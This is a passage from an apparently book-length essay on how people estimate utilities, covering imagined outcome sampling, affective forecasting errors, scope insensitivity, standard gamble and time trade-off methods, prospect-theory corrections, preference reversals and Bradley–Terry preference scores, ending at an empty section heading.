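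In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks use Russian roulette to show how someone who judges a choice by imagining a sample of its outcomes can miss a rare disaster. A player has a 5/6 chance of a thrill worth +1 and a 1/6 chance of death, worth −10⁹. Playing has an expected utility of about −167 million, and declining is worth 0. One imagined death outweighs any number of thrills that a person could imagine, so the player declines if at least one sample is a death. The chance that *n* samples include no death is (5/6)ⁿ. Agrawal and Danks calculate that this is 16.15% for ten samples, so the player notices the danger only 83.85% of the time. The player needs 51 samples to notice it 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, as it might be when riding a motorcycle without a helmet, the rider would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance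 of imagining it at least once.

Statisticians have a remedy called *importance sampling*. Instead of drawing outcomes with their real probabilities *p*, we draw them from another distribution, *q*, which includes the important ones more often. We then correct for this by giving each sample a weight of *p*/*q*:

Estimate = Σ w(oᵢ) × u(oᵢ) / Σ w(oᵢ), where w(o) = p(o) / q(o)

Each sum runs over the samples. The remaining question is which *q* to use. With a reasonable number of samples, most of the error in the estimate comes from its variance, meaning how much it would differ from one set of samples to the next. For *s* samples, the variance is roughly

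(1/s) × Σ p(o)² × (u(o) − E[U])² / q(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and E[U] is the true expected utility. Suppose we sample one outcome slightly more often and another slightly less. Raising *q*(*o*) reduces that outcome's part of the variance at a rate proportional to p(o)² × (u(o) − E[U])² / q(o)². If this rate were higher for one outcome than for another, we could reduce the total by moving some of the sampling towards it. At the minimum, the rates must therefore be equal. This means that p(o) × |u(o) − E[U]| / q(o) is the same for every outcome, and so

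q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E[U]|

An outcome should come to mind in proportion to its probability times the distance between its utility and the average utility. Lieder and colleagues call their practical versions of this rule *utility-weighted sampling*.

When there are only two outcomes, the exact rule samples each half the time, however rare or terrible one is. In Russian roulette, for example, let *p* be the probability of death and *D* the difference in utility between the thrill and death. The expected utility is (1 − *p*)*D* above the utility of death and *pD* below that of the thrill, so the rule gives death a weight of *p* × (1 − *p*)*D* and the thrill a weight of (1 − *p*) × *pD*, which are equal. A single sample therefore includes death only 50% of the time, but ten samples include it with a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

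Agrawal and Danks instead give a figure of 99.99% after one sample for this rule. Lieder and colleagues obtained that figure with a simpler rule, which weights each outcome by p(o) × |u(o)|. Under the simpler rule, death has a weight of 10⁹/6 and the thrill a weight of only 5/6.

| Outcomes come to mind in proportion to | Share of samples that are deaths | Chance that ten samples include death | Samples needed for a 99.99% chance |
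|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 16.7% | 83.85% | 51 |
| Probability × distance from expected utility | 50% | 99.9% | 14 |
| Probability × distance from zero | Over 99.9999% | Practically 100% | 1 |

Lieder and colleagues introduce the simpler rule because nobody could follow the exact one, which requires the expected utility that the person is trying to estimate. They suggest replacing the expected utility with the average result of similar past decisions, or with zero if the person has no idea what to expect. They measure utility as a gain or loss compared with declining, so zero means "no better or worse than not playing".

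Using zero is justified when the expected utility isn't too far from it, and in Russian roulette it is very far from it. The simpler rule still does better in the table because the exact rule minimises the error in the estimate, whereas the player needs to know only whether the expected utility of playing is positive or negative. A player who imagines one death will estimate it at −10⁹, which overstates the expected loss sixfold, but will still correctly decline.

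The simpler rule also explains why counting can work. Suppose someone can have $1 for certain or a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1, and that utility is proportional to money. The ticket turns out either $98 better than the sure dollar or $2 worse. Multiplying these differences by their probabilities gives 9.8 and 1.8, so the person imagines winning about 84% of the time. If they imagine two draws, count which option does better in each, and toss a coin if there is a tie, they will choose the ticket, the much better option, about 84% of the time. If they instead imagined two draws with the real probabilities and averaged the results, they would choose it only 19% of the time, because both draws would usually be losses.

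### Whether people's samples are weighted this way

Lieder and colleagues tested one of their predictions on 100 people recruited online, leaving out 22 who failed attention checks. Participants estimated how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and rated how extreme each event was. Across 37 events, they tended to overestimate more when the event was more extreme, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). The average estimate was about 160 times too high for murder and ten times too high for suicide, but 52% too low for moving home.

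This fits the theory only loosely, since the correlation for individual judgements was just 0.14. Murder is also rare and heavily reported, and earlier research had linked overestimates of deadly events to media coverage. Either the rarity or the coverage could inflate the estimates even if utility had no effect on what comes to mind.

Experiments on choice suggest a more limited effect. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants learned the odds from experience and then chose as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did. They neglected rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants chose which parts of a distribution to sample, and they looked at rare outcomes too often when the distribution was skewed. So people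 may give rare outcomes too much or too little attention, depending on the task. Neither experiment recorded what people imagine when they think about a decision such as changing careers.

The theory also requires people to correct for their own sampling. If Ruth imagines the software firm failing in eight scenes out of ten, she has to remember that this doesn't make failure 80% likely. If she forgets, she makes a prediction error, even if she knows exactly how bad each outcome would be.

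### Predicting how an outcome will feel

Sampling helps only if people can tell how good an outcome would be once they have imagined it. Psychologists have tested something close to this by comparing *affective forecasts*, which are people's predictions of how they will feel after an event, with how they actually feel afterward.

In one of six studies in *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused tenure, a permanent academic post. They compared these predictions with the happiness reported by former assistant professors whose tenure had already been decided. The assistant professors expected that being refused tenure would leave them much less happy for about five years than receiving it would. But the former assistant professors who had been refused tenure within the past five years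 were not reliably less happy than those who had received it.

Gilbert and colleagues explain this by a *psychological immune system*, mental processes that soften bad experiences, such as finding reasons why a loss didn't matter. People overlook these processes when they predict how they will feel. Another of the studies supported this explanation by varying how easily people could dismiss a rejection. Participants applied for a job and were rejected either by one interviewer who had asked irrelevant questions or by a panel that had asked sensible ones. They expected to feel equally bad in both cases, but ten minutes later those rejected by the single interviewer had recovered better, presumably because they could blame him.

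The tenure study compared different people, so it can't show how wrong any one professor's forecast was. The professors who were refused tenure may also have differed from the forecasters in other ways. Ruth's utility function covers everything she cares about, not only her happiness. An academic might be equally happy in another profession and still reasonably prefer to have spent her life on research. So the study shows an evaluation error only to the extent that the professors wanted tenure because they thought it would make them happy.

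A second cause of error is that the imagined scene is simplified. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe *focalism*, the tendency to overestimate how much we will think about an event and underestimate how much everything else will affect us. Football fans who imagine their team winning a big game picture the game, but not their deadlines at work the next day. In experiments by Wilson, Thalia Wheatley and colleagues in 2000, fans made more moderate predictions if they had first thought about what else they would be doing in the days after the game.

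David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found the same tendency in 1998 when they surveyed nearly 2,000 students in the American Midwest and southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives, and others guessed how someone like themselves in the other region would answer. Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied, but students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied. Comparing the regions drew their attention to the weather, which matters less in daily life than in such a comparison. Schkade and Kahneman called this the *focusing illusion*. Partial preferences are especially prone to it, because changing one property while holding the others fixed directs attention to that property.

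In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that these studies exaggerate the errors because participants misread the question. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how she will feel in general if her candidate loses. She may take this to mean how she will feel *about the loss*, and answer "terrible". After the election, the researcher asks how she feels in general without mentioning the loss, and she says "fine", because she is thinking about her whole day. Her answers differ even though she correctly predicted how she would feel about the loss. When Levine and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies, they found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings about an event more accurately than that of their feelings in general.

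Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out many studies with contrary results, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and merged experimental conditions meant to have opposite effects. The dispute is mainly about how strong a feeling is at first. Levine and colleagues accepted that people may overestimate how long feelings last, and duration probably matters more than initial strength for a decision like Ruth's, which affects years of her life.

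Even if Levine and colleagues are right, someone who judges outcomes by imagining them can still misjudge them. The voter's answer about the loss was accurate, but it would be a bad estimate of how good her life will be if her candidate loses. Ruth makes this mistake if she judges life at the hospital by how she would feel whenever she thought about having turned down the firm.

Forecasts can understate an outcome's effect as well as exaggerate it. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues in *Affective forecasting* that people probably undervalue relief from mental illness and chronic pain, because healthy people find these conditions hard to imagine and sufferers adapt to them less than to many other misfortunes. Toning down every forecast would therefore make these estimates worse.

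### Large numbers

People can imagine one suffering animal, or perhaps a dozen, but not 200,000. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to prevent migratory birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists use the term *scope insensitivity* for this tendency of people's valuations to barely change with the quantity of what they are valuing.

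Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that each group had pictured a similar scene, perhaps a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and turned their feeling about it into an amount of money. If so, the number of birds had little effect because it wasn't part of what they imagined.

A well-known weakness of the study is that the questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who cared about the survival of the species rather than about individual birds could sensibly have treated all three as small. We also shouldn't expect anyone to offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, because most households couldn't spare $8,000. These points might justify an increase much smaller than a hundredfold, but it is harder to explain why people who cared about each bird would offer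 almost nothing extra.

In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 later surveys that had tested for scope insensitivity, and found that in most of them people offered more for larger amounts. Desvousges and two colleagues replied in 2012 that this is a low standard, since an increase can be statistically detectable and still far too small. Whether an increase is too small depends on how much the person values the extra birds, which is what the survey was supposed to measure. But the original result is enough to show that we can't simply multiply a strong reaction to an imagined case by the number of cases, or trust that the reaction already accounts for that number. Someone comparing two charities may do better to imagine one beneficiary of each, judge how good the help would be, and then multiply by the number of people each charity would help.

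### Imagined and real moral choices

Moral philosophers and psychologists often ask what people would do in situations they will never face. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers can't stage this, but in 2018 Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets staged something similar with mice. Each participant saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both apparently connected to a machine that gave electric shocks. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful but not fatal shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Other participants only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

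Of the participants facing the cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined them. The participants had also answered traditional dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Their answers predicted some of what they thought and felt about the decision, such as how uncomfortable it made them, but not whether they pressed the button.

The experiment found a clear gap between groups, but its implications for values are uncertain. Different people took part in the two versions, and some who faced the cages may have suspected that the machine was fake. Preferences about people may also differ from preferences about mice, so it isn't surprising that a dilemma about human deaths was a poor predictor of choices about mice. In a published reply, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued that trolley dilemmas are most useful for studying how people think, not for predicting what they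 will do.

What a person does in a situation isn't always better evidence of their values than what they say when asked to imagine it. Someone with 20 seconds to decide may panic or press the button because it is the only thing to press. Someone reading a description has time to think but feels less of what is at stake. To decide which of the two shows what a person values, we need a view about which conditions lead people into error. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that we can't get one by observing more behaviour.

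### Thought experiments and a moral reasoner's values

A philosophical thought experiment uses the same steps as Ruth's imagined Tuesday, but with more control over what changes. Most people approve of diverting the trolley, but far fewer approve of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. If someone claims that only the number of deaths matters and then judges the two cases differently, the claim doesn't describe all of their moral judgements. Thought experiments are good at exposing this kind of conflict because real cases rarely differ in so few ways.

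The conflict doesn't show which side the person should reject. Their reluctance to push could express something they value, such as not using people as tools, or it could be a reaction they would disown on reflection. The philosopher Peter Singer takes the second view, arguing that people recoil from pushing because violence happened at close range for most of human history, and that this gives no reason to think pushing is worse. Someone who agrees with Singer may feel the same reluctance when imagining the footbridge as someone who doesn't.

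The reaction can also depend on things outside the story, such as which case a person considers first. In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people, and varied the order. Those who saw the case of pushing the man before the other trolley case were more likely to judge the two alike. The order influenced the philosophers about as much as everyone else. One answer to one version is therefore weak evidence of a person's values, and someone who wants to know their own should at least try the cases in both orders.

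Readers may not accept the story as written, either. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people condemned them but struggled to say why, which Haidt took as evidence that moral judgements don't come from reasoning. But in 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people didn't believe the encounter would do no harm. These people were judging a scene in which harm was still possible, so their reaction can't show how they value a harmless one.

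Even a reliable reaction to a well-understood pair of cases may not carry over to other cases. In 1988, the philosopher Shelly Kagan gave the name *additive fallacy* to the assumption that it does. Killing someone usually seems worse than letting them die. But if a murderer is about to strike, it may seem no worse to push him into a pit than to let him fall into it. If so, the difference between killing and letting die matters only in some situations, and no pair of cases can establish a fixed amount that it adds to the badness of an act. Similarly, if interesting work is worth having mainly because Ruth can talk about it with her friends in the evening, she will learn very little about the job in the city by imagining interesting work with those friends nearby.

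## Measuring utilities with ratings, gambles and trade-offs

People react to an outcome when they imagine it, but an expected-utility calculation requires a number. Economists and psychologists get that number through *elicitation*, which means finding out someone's preferences or utilities by asking questions or offering choices. They design the questions so that they can convert the answers into numbers. Much of this work comes from health economics, where researchers have to compare treatments for very different illnesses. The methods often produce different numbers for the same person and outcome, and researchers disagree about whether the person has one true number that the methods distort.

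### Four procedures

Suppose Daniel, one of Ruth's patients, has arthritis that makes walking painful. Health economists usually give full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and then estimate the utility of a condition like his on that scale.

Respondents give that number directly on a *rating scale*. In *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?*, respondents marked their own health on a 100-millimetre line from death to perfect health. If Daniel puts his mark at 60 millimetres, his utility is 60/100 = 0.6.

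The *time trade-off* measures how much life a person would give up to be well. For *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, interviewers offered people ten years in a described state of health or a shorter time in full health, and varied the shorter time until the two seemed equally good. Suppose Daniel is indifferent between ten years with arthritis and seven healthy years. If every year counts equally and a healthy year has a utility of 1, then the utility *u* of a year with arthritis satisfies 10 × *u* = 7, so *u* = 0.7.

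The *standard gamble* is the question we asked Ruth about the hospital. Daniel can either live with arthritis for certain or have a treatment that cures him with probability *p* and otherwise kills him at once. If he is indifferent when *p* is 80%, his utility for living with arthritis is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

In the *certainty equivalent* method, the questioner fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. Suppose Daniel would find 8 healthy years for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 20 healthy years or immediate death. On a scale where 20 years have a utility of 1 and immediate death has a utility of 0, 8 years have a utility of 0.5. The questioner can then ask how many years for certain would be as good as an even chance of 8 years or death, and that number of years has a utility of 0.25. A few such questions show how the value of life grows with its length.

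*Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999. The time trade-off was the most common method (40%), followed by the rating scale (31%) and the standard gamble (29%).

The choice of method can determine whether a treatment looks worth its price. Health economists multiply years of life by these utilities to get *quality-adjusted life years*. Curing Daniel for ten years adds 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 such years by the rating scale, 3 by the time trade-off and 2 by the standard gamble. The same cure therefore costs twice as much per quality-adjusted life year by the standard gamble as by the rating scale.

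### How far the methods disagree

Daniel's answers are invented, but their order is typical. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, asked 97 students in Rotterdam to value three health states using both the time trade-off and the standard gamble. Average values from the standard gamble were 0.09 to 0.13 higher for all three states. In *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, a study of two kinds of thyroid surgery, rating-scale scores were lower than standard-gamble scores in every scenario.

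Some groups show no such gap. The 109 patients in *Disparities between Ophthalmologists and Patients in Estimating Quality of Life* gave similar average answers on the rating scale and the time trade-off. Similar averages can still hide large differences between a person's two answers if some people's upward errors offset other people's downward errors.

Even a single method can give different scores for the same outcome. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) had members of the British public value three states of osteoarthritis using time trade-offs. Scores tended to be lower when the question covered a person's remaining life expectancy than when it covered ten years. If every year counts equally, the length of the period shouldn't affect the score.

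Experts have the same trouble when they judge something less personal than their own health. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute asked six researchers to use two methods to estimate the relative value of nine grants that the foundation Open Philanthropy made in 2018 for AI safety research. One method derived the values from comparisons between pairs of grants. The other used a tree, in which researchers compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and then compared the reference grants with a larger standard. Researchers gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right value. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

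The ranges were probably too narrow, as the organiser recognised. He also hadn't made clear whether they should cover all the possible outcomes of a grant or only uncertainty about its average value. Clearer instructions might have produced wider ranges that overlapped, but the midpoints could have stayed just as far apart.

### Why gambles and trade-offs give different answers

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe argue that even someone who always maximised expected utility would have no reason to space the marks on a rating scale to match their utilities. The marks might only put the outcomes in the right order, which isn't enough for decisions under uncertainty.

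The standard gamble and the time trade-off are better founded, because each would give the right number if its assumptions held. The time trade-off assumes that every year counts equally. If Daniel cares less about later years than earlier ones, 7 healthy years are worth more than 70% of 10. Suppose the value of *T* years is proportional to *T*^0.8. Then his utility is 0.7^0.8, or about 0.75, but the usual formula gives only 0.7. The standard gamble avoids this problem because the arthritis and the cure would last equally long.

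Health economists long treated this as the whole explanation for the gap. In *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, Bleichrodt (2002) argued that it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, standard-gamble answers would always fit people's other preferences at least as well as time trade-off answers do, and several studies had found the opposite. He identified three further influences.

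*Probability weighting* means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. People typically give too much weight to chances below roughly 35% and too little to chances above it. If someone is indifferent between living with a condition and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of a cure, but gives that chance the weight of a 55% chance, the condition's utility is 0.55 rather than 0.70.

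*Loss aversion* means that losses count for more than gains of the same size, measured from some reference point. If Daniel's reference point is life with arthritis, death is a loss and the cure is a gain, so he demands better odds before he will gamble. In the time trade-off, he gives up fewer years because he is reluctant to lose them. Both answers make arthritis look milder than it is to him. If we asked how many years with arthritis would be as good as 7 healthy years, he would be losing health instead of years, and loss aversion would lower the utility we measure for arthritis.

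*Scale compatibility* is a tendency to give extra weight to the quantity in which the answer is expressed. Daniel answers the time trade-off in years, so he pays more attention to the years he would lose than to the health he would gain.

| Influence | Effect on the time trade-off | Effect on the standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Later years count for less | Lowers utilities | None |
| Probability weighting | None | Usually raises them |
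| Loss aversion | Raises them | Raises them |
| Scale compatibility | Raises them | Could go either way |

The errors in the time trade-off partly cancel. This could explain why it sometimes fits people's preferences better, even though it rests on a false assumption about the value of time. Correcting only that assumption would then make the results worse. However, *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time tradeoff utilities* tried various corrections on 45 people's answers about arthritis and argues that time trade-off utilities are too high overall.

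### Correcting the answers

If we know how large these influences are, we can calculate backwards from an answer to a utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed doing this with *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. Let *u* be the utility of living with arthritis. A cure is then a gain of 1 − *u* and death a loss of *u*. At the point of indifference, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

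w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that a person gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is how many times more heavily losses count than gains. Solving for *u* gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Without probability weighting or loss aversion, this reduces to *u* = *p*. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 from choices about money. Their estimates also give a weight of about 0.61 to an 80% chance of a gain and about 0.26 to a 20% chance of a loss. With these values, Daniel's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.61 / (0.61 + 2.25 × 0.26), or about 0.51.

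A correction of this size could change Ruth's decision. Her answer of 70% gave the hospital a utility of 0.7. If she is as loss-averse as Tversky and Kahneman's typical person and took the hospital as her reference point, the corrected utility is about 0.42. The firm's contract had a utility of 0.6, so in that case she should join the firm.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their corrections removed the discrepancies between standard gambles and certainty equivalents in an experiment. Lipman and colleagues measured each student's own probability weights, loss aversion and valuation of time. The median student gave losses twice the weight of gains. The table shows the average utilities before and after correction.

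| State of health | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight pain and slight problems with usual activities | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Severe pain, moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

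After correction, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. But the corrected numbers are hard to believe. A utility of about 0.5 means a year with slight problems in walking and usual activities is worth only half a healthy year, whereas the Dutch national figure for that state is 0.876. The agreement also depended on how Lipman and colleagues estimated the corrections. When they fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using the measured points, the gap between the methods remained.

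The correction also requires a guess about the reference point, the outcome people compare the others with. Stiggelbout and Van Osch had 45 healthy people think aloud as they answered standard gambles to find out which outcome they used. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may use full health instead of the illness, in which case the formula wouldn't apply to them.

Loss aversion also varies in strength across settings. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, the experimenters created a "loss" by first giving participants money, but most participants seem to have considered only what they would end up with. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, however, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) dispute claims that loss aversion disappears when little is at stake.

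Whether to correct for loss aversion is also a question of values. Bleichrodt regards it as a bias that shouldn't influence recommendations, while Lipman and colleagues decline to call it irrational. If Ruth demands good odds because she would bitterly regret giving up a secure post, that regret belongs in her description of the failed firm, and correcting for it would remove something she cares about.

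### Avoiding probability weights

Wakker and Deneffe's *trade-off method* makes it unnecessary to know how someone weights probabilities. (It is different from the time trade-off.) In one of their experiments, people chose between two investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The participants didn't know the candidates' chances. With sums in thousands of marks, the choice was as follows:

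| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Old investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | *x*₁ |

Participants stated the *x*₁ that would make the investments equally good. At that point, what they lose by switching if candidate 1 wins balances what they gain if candidate 2 wins. If *a* and *b* are the weights that they give to the two candidates' victories,

b × (u(x₁) − u(100)) = a × (u(80) − u(10))

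They then answered the same question with *x*₁ in place of 100, and gave a new amount, *x*₂:

b × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = a × (u(80) − u(10))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the rise in utility from *x*₁ to *x*₂ equals the rise from 100 to *x*₁ for any *a* and *b* that stay the same from one question to the next.

The 13 finance researchers who completed the experiment gave average answers of 215, 345, 503 and 709. Each step up to these amounts adds the same utility, but the steps grow from 115 to 206, so extra money matters less to people who have more.

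Another experiment used years of life. Participants started from 6 years, and their next four answers averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5. If we give 6 years a utility of 0 and the last answer a utility of 1, the three in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Twenty of the participants also valued their own three middle answers by the standard gamble, which should have produced the same utilities but gave averages of 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. In both experiments, the standard gamble made people look more averse to risk than the trade-off method did.

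The trade-off questions always came first, so some of the difference may be due to practice or fatigue. The method is also demanding, because each answer becomes part of the next question. Wakker and Deneffe had to leave out 13 of the 54 people in the experiment on years of life, four of them because no lifespan was long enough to make the last pair of options equal. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) point out in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* that, under prospect theory, the method measures utility for gains and for losses only separately. The questioner must also be able to vary an outcome in small steps, which is possible with money or years but not with life at the hospital.

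### Preference reversals

So far, the disagreements have concerned how good an outcome is. Methods can also disagree about which of two options is better. In 1973, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet gives an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
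- The long shot gives a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When choosing between them, the gamblers picked each about equally often. They also stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, which is its certainty equivalent in chips. The long shot got the higher price in about 88% of cases. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

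Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 15. They prefer the safer bet to the long shot, find the long shot as good as 15 chips, prefer 15 chips to 8, and find 8 chips as good as the safer bet. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from careless experiments. They repeated the experiment in 1979 with controls for 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, and the reversals persisted.

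Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated the cause of the reversals in 1990 by adding a choice between each bet and a fixed sum. They found that only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices. About two thirds occurred because people priced the long shot above a sum they would choose over it. This fits scale compatibility, because stating a price in money draws attention to the largest prize. *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception* instead attributes reversals to people's vague understanding of numerical probabilities. On that account, someone who isn't sure what a 2/12 chance amounts to has no single price for the bet.

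Reversals can also occur without uncertainty. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Among people who saw only one, those shown the larger dictionary offered $20 and those shown the smaller one offered $24. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

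Seeing the options together helps with the dictionaries, where the number of entries matters to the user and is hard to judge without a comparison. But Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that comparing options also exaggerates differences that people would hardly notice once they were living with one of them. If Ruth compares the two job offers side by side, a slightly larger flat in the city may influence her more than it should, as the weather did when students compared California with the Midwest.

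### A distorted value or a constructed one

One interpretation of this evidence is that Daniel has a stable utility for his arthritis, which each method distorts in its own way. Someone who knows the distortion can then remove it. Bleichrodt's corrections rely on this view. Slovic came to believe instead that people often *construct* their preferences when asked for them, from whatever the question makes prominent. In that case, Daniel may have had no utility for his arthritis before he was asked, and a corrected answer is also a construction.

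The agreement between Lipman and colleagues' corrected figures is only weak evidence of a stable value, since both sets of figures are implausibly low. Consistent answers aren't strong evidence either. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described experiments in which people heard an unpleasant noise and were asked whether they would hear it again for a particular sum, which was low for some and high for others. They then said how much money they would need to hear it again. Everyone demanded more for longer noises, but those who had started with the high sum demanded more throughout. Their answers were consistent with one another even though an arbitrary number had influenced how high they were.

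Reversals can also disappear with experience. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people lose money on their contradictory answers by trading with them, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. Plott and others think such practice helps people discover what they wanted all along, but people might equally be learning to keep their answers consistent.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning people to start with either the standard gamble or the time trade-off. Each person would then use the other method and revise their answers until the two sets matched. If people have stable utilities, both groups should settle on similar numbers and give them again some months later. If people construct their preferences, the group that started with the standard gamble should settle on higher numbers. Participants would have to work alone, because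 discussion could also bring their numbers closer together. The researchers who valued the grants mostly agreed after an hour's discussion, but perhaps because they learned from one another or yielded to social pressure.

A correction that closes the gap between averages could still be wrong for most people in the sample, so it would also help to test whether corrections work for individuals. If loss aversion distorts a stable utility, a person's loss aversion in one task should predict how far apart their answers are in another.

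The result may depend on how familiar the person is with the outcome. Daniel has lived with arthritis for years, whereas the students in Lipman and colleagues' study were mostly imagining illnesses they had never had. Ruth knows the hospital well and the software firm hardly at all, so she is more likely to have a settled view of the hospital.

Incomplete preferences would produce some of the same disagreements without any distortion. Suppose Ruth definitely prefers the hospital when the gamble offers less than a 50% chance of the thriving firm and the gamble when it offers more than 75%, but has no preference in between. The standard gamble makes her name a single point in that range, and another method may lead her to name a different one. The value of the firm's contract, 0.6, is also in that range, so whether the hospital ranks above the contract could depend on which question she answered.

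## Fitting one scale to many comparisons

When we ask about one outcome at a time, the number we get depends on how we ask. We can instead ask someone to compare outcomes two at a time, then fit a single set of numbers to the answers as closely as possible. Each of these numbers is a *preference score*. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) cite an argument that most people can rank only five to nine things at once but can manage to compare two. But the answers usually conflict, and different rules for resolving the conflicts give different scores.

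### Scores from repeated choices

Suppose Ruth is looking at flats in the city, in case she joins the software firm. A friend asks her about flats A and B on ten different days, and she picks A seven times. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn this kind of wavering into a distance. He assumed that a person's feeling about an item varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with an average μ and a spread σ. On each occasion, the person picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the two feelings vary independently, then

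P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If we choose the unit so that the square root equals 1, a 70% chance of picking A puts it 0.52 above B.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores. The odds of picking A are *e* raised to the difference *s*_A − *s*_B, so odds of 7 to 3 give a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The two models use different units but make almost the same predictions. If Ruth also picks B over C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will pick A over C 84.5% of the time, and Thurstone's model with equal spreads predicts 85.3%. With many items, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

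Both models assume that one scale lies behind all the choices. If Ruth usually picks A over B and B over C, then under either model she must also usually pick A over C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that developers impose this requirement when they use the Bradley–Terry model to train language models on people's ratings, and that it is stricter than the usual economic test of whether choices fit some utility function.

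The distances between the scores come entirely from how often Ruth wavers. If two flats are identical except that one costs £1 less a month, she will pick the cheaper one every time. The fitted gap between them then has no upper limit, because a larger gap always makes her choices more probable. The gap between A and B is small, even though that choice may affect her life far more. So the scores measure how reliably she picks one item over another, which isn't always how much better she thinks it is.

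The statistician Jonas Moss distinguishes asking whether losing an arm or a leg would be worse from asking how many times worse it would be. Only the second question gives a proper measure of scale, but it is much harder to answer.

### Scores from stated differences

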